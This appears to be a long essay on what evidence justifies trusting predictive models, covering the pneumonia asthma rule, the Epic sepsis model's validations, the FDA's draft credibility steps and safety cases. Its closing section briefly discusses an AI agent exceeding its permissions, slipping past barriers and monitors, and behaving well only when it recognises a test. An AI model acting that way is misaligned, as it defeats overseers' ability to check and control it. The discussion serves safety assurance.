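Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes when users find that the model's reasoning matches their own idea of sound reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is justified only if both the model and the evaluation are trustworthy, and an evaluation is trustworthy if only a model that keeps the contract could pass it.

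An i.i.d. test often doesn't meet that standard. The star-and-moon network, for example, passed one by relying on location. Jacovi and colleagues add that test data support extrinsic trust only if the data represent the conditions the contract covers, those conditions hardly change over time, and the score measures what the contract promises.

A user can also rely on an expert who has examined the model. Even if the expert studied its reasoning, the user's trust is still extrinsic because it depends on the expert's word.

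A convincing explanation or an impressive test score can lead users to place either kind of trust in a model that doesn't deserve it. To check for this, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring users' trust before and after making the model worse or better.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an opaque predictor for the same reason they may rely on a drug with an unknown mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

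People who demand explanations often have something like structural engineering in mind, where an engineer can calculate the loads on a bridge and justify each decision from known causes. London accepts this standard for bridges but says that medical knowledge of causes is too incomplete to meet it. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. When they decide how a treatment will suit a patient unlike those in the trials, they draw on associations they can't fully state, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently.

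London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

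London's last premise is that accuracy matters to patients. A less accurate predictor misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. He argues that a general preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for these errors.

None of this justifies trusting a predictor just because it scores well on i.i.d. test data. London wants each predictor limited to specific tasks, much as a drug is approved for specific conditions. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. A trial should then compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep checking it after they adopt it.

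The comparison with drugs supports these stricter demands. A randomised trial can show that lithium causes an improvement because it assigns patients to the drug at random, whereas an i.i.d. test shows only that a predictor's outputs match recorded outcomes. An equivalent trial of the predictor would choose at random which patients' doctors use it, then compare how the patients fare.

However, a predictor is more sensitive to local conditions than a drug. Lithium has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a predictor's inputs depend on equipment and record-keeping, which a hospital can change overnight. Continued checking would detect any resulting loss of accuracy only after the predictor had made some mistakes.

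### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a philosophical theory that supports a similar position. They start from computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost nothing a large simulation produced.

Computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works to trust it.

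Goldman doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They describe four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures give the same result.
- The record of successes and failures of the techniques involved.
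- The knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence on its own.

Two simulations of an epidemic illustrate robustness analysis. One represented individual people in Italy, and the other tracked travel between populations. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. The agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing, while the difference shows that the predicted size depends on the modelling assumptions.

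Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models come from the same pipeline. The retrained BERT models, for example, made the same mistakes on passive sentences. Robustness analysis needs models that are different enough to be unlikely to share a mistake.

Durán and Formanek don't say how much reliability each source of evidence provides. They also leave open where the justification ends, since the methods used to check a simulation need checking themselves.

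*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medical AI and argues that doctors can have reason to trust its results without more transparency. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning in general and adds an example of a high score that should not inspire trust. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, was 0.954, which Durán treats as 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

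Durán still considers the network unreliable. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was given only faces. Developers can also get a high score through their choice of data and settings. Durán therefore judges reliability by more than technical performance, also asking whether a system properly uses scientific knowledge and withstands debate among scientists and the public.

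Durán can reach this verdict without looking inside the network, but someone still has to judge whether faces are a sensible basis for inferring criminality. That is a judgment about reasons, so this version of reliabilism includes part of its opponents' position.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to try on patients.

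*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that was trained on data about pneumonia patients and produced rules people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk.

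The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

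Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible model that people can still read. It calculates the risk of death as

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can look at the asthma term and set it to zero or make it positive. In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns too.

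AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, says that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about either. This evidence is indirect, but it supports the researchers' fear that asthma wasn't the only problem.

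The new model was readable and at least as accurate as the alternatives in the study, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. London's charge of a lethal prejudice applies only if the opaque model is more accurate.

### What a trial would have found

The pneumonia models estimated a patient's risk of death under the care that hospitals usually gave. To decide whether to send someone home, a doctor needs to know the risk at home. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of asthma patients die if they receive intensive care and 25% die if they go home. If a is the share who receive intensive care, their overall risk is

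0.05a + 0.25(1 − a)

When 95% of a patient group receives hospital care, the group's risk is 6%, well below the 11% we assume for other patients. If a hospital uses this low figure to send the whole group home, none of them receive that care and their risk rises to 25%. The prediction becomes wrong because people act on it. No i.i.d. test could reveal this, since every patient in the test was treated under the old practice.

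A randomised trial could reveal the harm to asthma patients, but only if somebody analysed their results separately. Suppose that 5% of patients have asthma, and that using the predictor quadruples their death rate but lowers the death rate among the others from 11% to 9.5%. The overall death rate would still fall from about 10.8% to 10.3%, so the trial would look like a success.

Each arm of 10,000 patients would include 500 with asthma. About 125 of them would die in the arm that used the predictor, compared with 30 in the other, and anyone who compared the two numbers would notice the difference. But if the affected group made up only one patient in a thousand, each arm would include ten such patients. The expected deaths would be 2.5 and 0.6, a gap that chance could easily produce.

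A trial can't check every group, and patients may die before it finds a problem. The researchers in the 1990s found the danger by reading a rule, before any patient was at risk. Knowing the reason for a pattern also helps people predict failures that no trial has covered. For example, someone who knows that intensive care explains the asthma pattern can expect the pattern to disappear in a hospital with no free intensive-care beds.

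London replies that the model was right about a different question, which patients were most likely to die under standard practice, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision its data couldn't support. Caruana now makes a similar point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), where he describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

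London adds that every patient's outcome reflects the care that patient received, which is a problem for readable models too. Experts noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew. They had no reason to change the cancer term, which raised the risk as they expected, but its size also depends on how hospitals treated patients with cancer. Reading a model therefore exposes this flaw more reliably in implausible patterns than in plausible ones. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against treating the model's terms as causes.

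In the asthma case, both sides rely on knowing that hospitals gave these patients extra care. London needs this knowledge to decide what the model is fit for, and Caruana and colleagues need it to recognise the rule as dangerous. It is a fact about hospitals, so neither a test score nor inspecting a network would have revealed it. The readable rule gave the researchers a reason to look for it.

### Explanations for doctors and for auditors

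This question is disputed in medicine. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) oppose relying on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients, because the explanations can mislead even when the prediction is right. They prefer rigorous validation on held-out data and at other institutions.

Explanations can still be useful. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it on thousands of cases, but a doctor with one patient and one explanation usually can't. The researchers in the pneumonia project used the asthma rule as an auditor would.

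The objection to explanations also applies less to the readable model that Caruana and colleagues built. Many explanation methods describe an opaque model after it has given its answer, and the description may be wrong. In the readable model, the curves are the calculation itself, so they correctly show what determined the output. Someone reading them may still mistake an association for a cause.

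The dispute has continued. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods but concede that some criticisms are valid. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, accept that a persuasive explanation may be poor evidence that a prediction is dependable, and ask what an explanation should enable a doctor, a patient or a hospital to understand and do.

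There is little evidence yet that explaining a predictor's outputs helps clinicians make better decisions. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of predictors for kidney disease, found no study that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians. The studies also generally hadn't tested whether explanations changed decisions or made diagnoses more accurate.

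Other research has measured whether explanations increase clinicians' trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten such studies, in which trust rose in five, didn't change significantly in three, and could rise or fall in two. The five increases don't show that explanations helped, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, says that trust in a tool should depend on how well it performs its intended task, including for groups of patients that are often missing from training data. The society expects the most convincing evidence to come from use in practice, if the tool improves outcomes or decisions compared with current care.

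### Valid features that nobody intended

Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that a predictor can rely on patterns people don't perceive and still be right about new examples.

The researchers took ordinary photographs and randomly chose a new class for each. They altered each photograph, too slightly for people to notice, until a trained network assigned it to the new class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat", so the labels would seem meaningless to a person.

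A new network trained on this collection still classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs much better than chance. The visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned from the imperceptible changes. The same patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their classes.

Such features are unintended, but they aren't just accidents of the training set. Whether they are acceptable depends on the use. A program that sorts holiday photographs can rely on them as long as ordinary cameras preserve them, but a security system can't, because an attacker could change them without anyone noticing.

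In the pneumonia data, the model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea hadn't been measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. The predicted risk jumped at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have affected patients' activity, their insurance and how soon they sought care. Both patterns may be real, but the first would weaken if a hospital began testing everyone, and the second might change with the retirement age.

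People disagree about how welcome such discoveries are. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers wanted to discover new patterns, while the clinicians relied on established medical knowledge. Experts could never learn anything from a predictor that had to use only reasons they already accept. Those reasons can also be wrong, as the history of mastectomy shows.

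A better requirement is that a predictor's reasons stay valid in use, whether or not a person would have thought of them. Let E be all the conditions in which people will use the predictor, including any changes that its use brings about. A feature Z is then a valid basis for predicting an outcome Y if

P(Y | Z) is about the same in the training distribution and throughout E

Asthma fails this requirement because acting on the prediction changes the care patients receive. Surgical ink meets it for sorting an archive of marked photographs but not for diagnosis. The requirement is slightly too strict, because even a good symptom will indicate a different probability if the disease becomes twice as common, and users can often correct for that by recalibrating the predictor.

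Nobody can observe all of E in advance, so familiar reasons are valuable even if they aren't strictly necessary. People know a lot about when an animal's shape will be visible, so they can expect a predictor that relies on shape to struggle in fog. They have no comparable knowledge of an imperceptible pattern and have to find its limits by testing. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records a related view, that explainability is a way to establish trust and control rather than an end in itself.

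### When each argument succeeds

The argument from behaviour succeeds when evaluators can observe many cases under the real conditions of use and soon learn the outcomes. The evaluation also has to include the effects of acting on the predictions, as a randomised trial does. Afterwards, the conditions have to stay much the same, or somebody has to notice when they change.

How many cases are enough depends on the harm that a failure would cause. If a predictor has no serious failures in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

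3/n

If a predictor handles 3,000 test cases without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious failure rate is about 0.1%. That may be reassuring for a clinic with 200 patients a year, but a system that handles a million cases could fail seriously 1,000 times at that rate. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

Knowing a predictor's reasons is most useful where testing falls short because failures are rare, irreversible or likely to follow a change that no trial included. But the reasons have to be the ones that determine the output, and someone has to understand the subject well enough to judge when they will hold. Engineers understand bridges that well, but doctors often don't understand drugs that well, so demanding familiar reasons may only encourage them to accept a plausible theory.

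The two kinds of evidence can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The asthma rule shows which patients a trial should examine separately, and a trial can show whether an accepted reason leads to better decisions. If a predictor relies on patterns that nobody understands, and its failures are too rare or too dangerous to measure in a trial, neither kind of evidence justifies trusting it, however high its i.i.d. score is.

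## What evidence should be required before a deployed system is trusted?

By 2021, hundreds of hospitals in the United States were using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who might develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives. The model, part of Epic Systems' medical-records software, calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record several times an hour, and a high score triggers an alert. Epic's internal documents gave the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, as 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

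*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 843 of these and missed the other 1,709. It also raised alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Of the patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and an early warning could have helped these patients most.

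### Predicting what doctors already suspect

The gap came largely from how Epic had defined the model's target. As University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, the developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. They also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model can do well on that target by picking up signs that doctors are already concerned, so Epic's test did not measure the performance hospitals needed. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

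In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing mattered across 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

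| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis, alerts that were right 5% of the time told staff almost nothing.

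Some of the fall occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from staff. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third kinds of test, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 measures how much harder early prediction is, only about 0.06 of Epic's 0.15 drop comes from its reliance on what clinicians did.

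The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. It used the highest score from each stay up to the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so patients who stayed for days without developing sepsis had more opportunities to get a high score.

### Which missing evidence would have revealed the problem?

A larger i.i.d. test would not have helped, because the extra patients would have had the same kind of labels and the same timing. The most useful missing test, shown in the last row of the table, requires no new patients. It only requires discarding every score that came after staff had acted. Labels based on clinical criteria instead of billing codes would also have exposed part of the gap.

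A list of the model's inputs would have given people a reason to run that test. The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. People could have seen the danger without examining the model's calculations, although the list alone couldn't show how much the model relied on antibiotics.

Testing the Epic sepsis model at several hospitals would have shown that its performance varied between them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Across published validations, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The studies used different cut-off times and ways of scoring,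 so differences between hospitals account for only part of that range.

A warning system with poor discrimination can still be useful. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* describes a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes when staff used Epic's warnings. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Epic replied to the 2024 study by pointing to published benefits at hospitals with different workflows. An alert can speed up treatment even if the doctor would have reached the same conclusion an hour later. The MetroHealth result is good evidence for using the system as staff there did, but it doesn't show that the model can find patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

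### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the staff's first sepsis-related order. The new version therefore depends much less on clinicians having already acted.

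Most alerts were still false. When each health system set its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* warns about this kind of obstacle. Researchers usually validate models on past records, which can't show whether the necessary data will be available at the bedside or whether staff will act on the prediction.

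In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the new version on patients from their own hospitals in Massachusetts, then tested it silently, scoring 198,494 later visits without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, but 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions. The 0.89 also combines very different patients. Two thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was rare among them. For patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75.

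Even the Sepsis-3 definition may set the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the definition. A warning three hours before a patient meets the definition could therefore come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment. Wong and colleagues report more encouraging results. Among the cases the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

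### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a procedure for deciding what evidence a model needs. The proposal applies to models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it wouldn't have covered Epic's hospital software. By then, FDA staff had seen more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. The proposal is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

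The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, "established through the collection of credibility evidence". On this definition, even a model that works well has no credibility until someone has gathered that evidence.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary medicine, Drug A. The example continues below through the other four steps, with invented figures.

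1. The company defines the question of interest. In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. Some participants turned out to be at low risk. The question is which ones can go home after their dose.
2. The company defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope. The model will sort participants into low and high risk from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else will determine who goes home.
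3. The company assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The influence is high because the model decides alone. The consequence is high because a participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.
4. The company writes a plan to establish credibility, which describes the model, its training data and its test. It promises to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the people rated low risk will have the reaction. Even if none of them do, this takes about 600 low-risk participants, because 3/600 is 0.5%. They will come from a separate trial.
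5. The company carries out the plan. The model rates 600 participants as low risk, but four of them have the reaction, a rate of 0.67%.
6. The company reports the results and any departures from the plan. For example, if it left out 40 patients because their clinic used different laboratory equipment, the report has to say so.
7. The company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. This one isn't.

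Under the draft, the company can then reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a doctor's examination. It can also add training data, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards such as remote monitoring at home, choose a different modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. Suppose all four participants were taking the same blood thinner. The company could exclude people who take it, but it would need a new test, because it chose that rule after seeing which patients had the reaction.

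The plan also has to specify what counts as a reaction. Everyone in the earlier trials was in hospital, where staff could treat a reaction at once. If the company counted only reactions that ended badly, it would underestimate the danger to people at home, much as the pneumonia data underestimated the danger to asthma patients.

### Influence and consequence

The FDA rates influence and consequence separately, then combines them in a grid. In its example, an AI system checks photographs of every vial of Drug B, an injectable medicine, to see whether the vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures a sample of vials from each batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

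The same predictor can therefore need more or less evidence depending on who else checks the result. Requiring a doctor's signature may not lower the model's influence, even if a company claims it does, because the doctor may approve whatever the model recommends. To address this, the FDA asks companies to test how the person and the model perform together when a person takes part in the decision. For Drug A, such a test would show how many of the four wrongly rated participants the doctor would have kept in hospital.

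The grid is a guide to judgement. The draft sets no numerical threshold for high risk and no minimum accuracy for any level of risk. It says only that the requirements for performance and documentation should increase with the risk, and it encourages companies to discuss those requirements with the agency before testing.

### What the procedure inherits from engineering

The FDA says the ideas behind the first three steps come from ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification and validation, which Durán and Formanek also list among their grounds for trusting a simulation.

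The society wrote the standard for models based on physics, such as a simulation of the stress on an artificial heart valve. The equations in such a model contain much of what the engineer assumes about the valve. If the simulation agrees with measurements at several pressures, the engineer has some reason, based on known physics, to trust it at a pressure in between. A trained predictor has no such equations. Its designers can check the software for errors, but they can't compare a learned rule with a law of nature it was supposed to follow.

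The FDA therefore adopted the standard's method for framing the question and assessing risk, but filled the later steps with requirements about data, training and testing. As a result, the choice of test data matters more than it would for a physics-based model. Under the draft, test data should be independent of the development data, and companies should explain how the test data apply to the context of use.

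### What the rules ask about reasons

For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a description of the inputs, the architecture, how features were selected and why that type of model was chosen. This information could help a reviewer notice a suspicious input, such as the antibiotics in Epic's model. The FDA also warns that a model can learn features that are specific to one group of patients and have little to do with anatomy or disease.

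The draft doesn't require a company to show why the model gives a particular answer. If an opaque model performs well enough on suitable, independent data, the company could in principle establish its credibility through performance alone. People who compare opaque predictors to drugs with unknown mechanisms hold a similar view, and this position is at least consistent for an agency that approves such drugs. Its weakness is that someone has to know which conditions could make the predictor fail in order to choose suitable data.

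Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also concentrates on performance. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and many systems that employers use in recruitment. Its duties do not yet apply, but when they do, providers will have to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain them throughout the system's life. They will also have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

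The robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for further learning. The cybersecurity duties include protection against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 doesn't require providers to show that correct answers depend on the intended features, although Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output.

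The European duties apply to a product with an intended purpose, whereas the FDA starts with one question and considers how much the answer depends on the model. The sepsis case shows why a duty to declare accuracy might not be enough. Epic could truthfully have declared an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 under its own definition of sepsis, but buyers would also have needed to know when the scores were taken, which patients they covered and what counted as a case.

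### One version and one use

Evidence about a predictor can stop applying even if nobody changes the predictor. The share of alerts that are right, for instance, depends on how common the disease is:

share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Suppose these are 60% and 90%. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 31% of the alerts will be right, but in one where 2% do, only 11% will be. With so many false alerts, staff at the second hospital might start to ignore every alert.

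A retrained model has to be tested again because it is a new predictor and may fail a stress test that its predecessor passed. For example, each health system in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted the second version of the Epic model to its own patients, and the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 14 at the University of Michigan. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

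Frequent updates make a deployed model harder to evaluate. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* points out that if a model changes after every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. An evaluator can then assess the updating procedure over time, but not any one version in much detail.

Under the FDA's approach, a change may require a company to repeat parts of its plan, including retraining and retesting the model, depending on how much the change affects performance and how risky the model is. Manufacturers can also agree in advance on how they will handle certain changes. An organisation that uses a language model over the internet needs a comparable rule. It should record which version it tested, find out when the provider replaces that version, and then rerun the tests that justified using the model.

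### What monitoring can and cannot add

Monitoring can detect changes that nobody predicted, such as a new kind of patient or a new way of keeping records. To be useful, a monitoring plan must state what will be done when a change is detected. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a hospital reviews the model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence shifts by more than 10%. Such plans seem uncommon. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

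An increase in rare failures can take a long time to detect. Suppose a hospital uses a predictor on 3,000 patients a quarter, and new equipment doubles the rate of serious failures from 1 to 2 per 1,000, raising the expected number from three a quarter to six. At the old rate, chance alone would produce six or more failures in about 8% of quarters, so one bad quarter is weak evidence that the rate has risen. A year with 24 failures instead of the expected 12 would be convincing, but by then the new equipment would have caused about 12 additional failures.

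Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that evaluators use to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls these actions confounding medical interventions. Suppose a predictor issues alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment protects 30 of those 40. The records will show only 10 bad outcomes, so an evaluator who relies on them will conclude that 10% of the alerts were right, when 40% were. This underestimate grows as treatment prevents more bad outcomes.

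With sepsis, the error can go the other way. Sepsis-3 identifies an infection partly by the doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may lead a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so monitoring based on it can't count those failures.

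Because staff never see the scores, a silent test like that of Dutta and colleagues avoids these distortions but can't show whether the scores help patients. A hospital could measure both accuracy and the effect on patients by withholding the scores for a random share of cases, but those patients would go without a possibly useful warning.

### Systems whose uses nobody can list

A general-purpose language model has no single context of use. People may ask it to write a poem, interpret a blood test or operate a computer, and its developer can't test every possibility before release. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate shows roughly how much a list of uses leaves out. Suppose a developer sorts a random sample of 10,000 requests into kinds, and 800 of those kinds appear exactly once. About 800/10,000, or 8%, of future requests will be of kinds missing from the sample. This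 assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, so the estimate will be too low if people invent new uses.

An organisation that adopts the model for one job can still follow the FDA's steps. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters, for example, can define the question, estimate the harm if a summary omits a drug allergy, and test one version of the model on its own letters. The evidence from that test won't support using the same model to recommend doses.

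The developer, by contrast, must decide whether to release the model at all. Researchers have proposed using safety cases for this decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models use them to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

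A safety case doesn't have to list every use of a system, because it focuses on the harms that must be prevented in all of them. For an AI agent that edits software for a company, the main claim might be that it won't do serious damage outside the files it has permission to change. The developer could support this with three further claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the agent rarely tries to exceed its permission, that technical barriers stop it when it does, and that a monitor catches attempts that get past the barriers.

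The argument also depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attempts. If the barriers let through 5% of harmful attempts and the monitor misses 5% of those, one attempt in 400 succeeds. But if both are weak against the same trick, the monitor may miss every attempt that passes the barriers, and one in 20 succeeds. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases, so the developer has to test them together.

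The claim about the agent's own behaviour is the hardest to support. If the agent can recognise a test, good behaviour during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. METR had a similar concern about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence about the agent's reasoning matters more than it does for a sepsis score, because a developer can't wait for a catastrophe to check its safety case, whereas a hospital can eventually compare its scores with patient outcomes.

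A claim that a model is safe depends on how the model is released. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without those controls, so a safety case for the service doesn't cover publication. Risk can also arise before any release. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it assesses severe risks from the models it deploys externally and, in some cases, from models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

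The developer usually writes the safety case and benefits if reviewers accept it, so someone independent should look for missing hazards and test the assumptions. Even a sound case establishes only that the risk is acceptable under the stated conditions, not that the model summarises discharge letters accurately.

### Matching reliance to evidence

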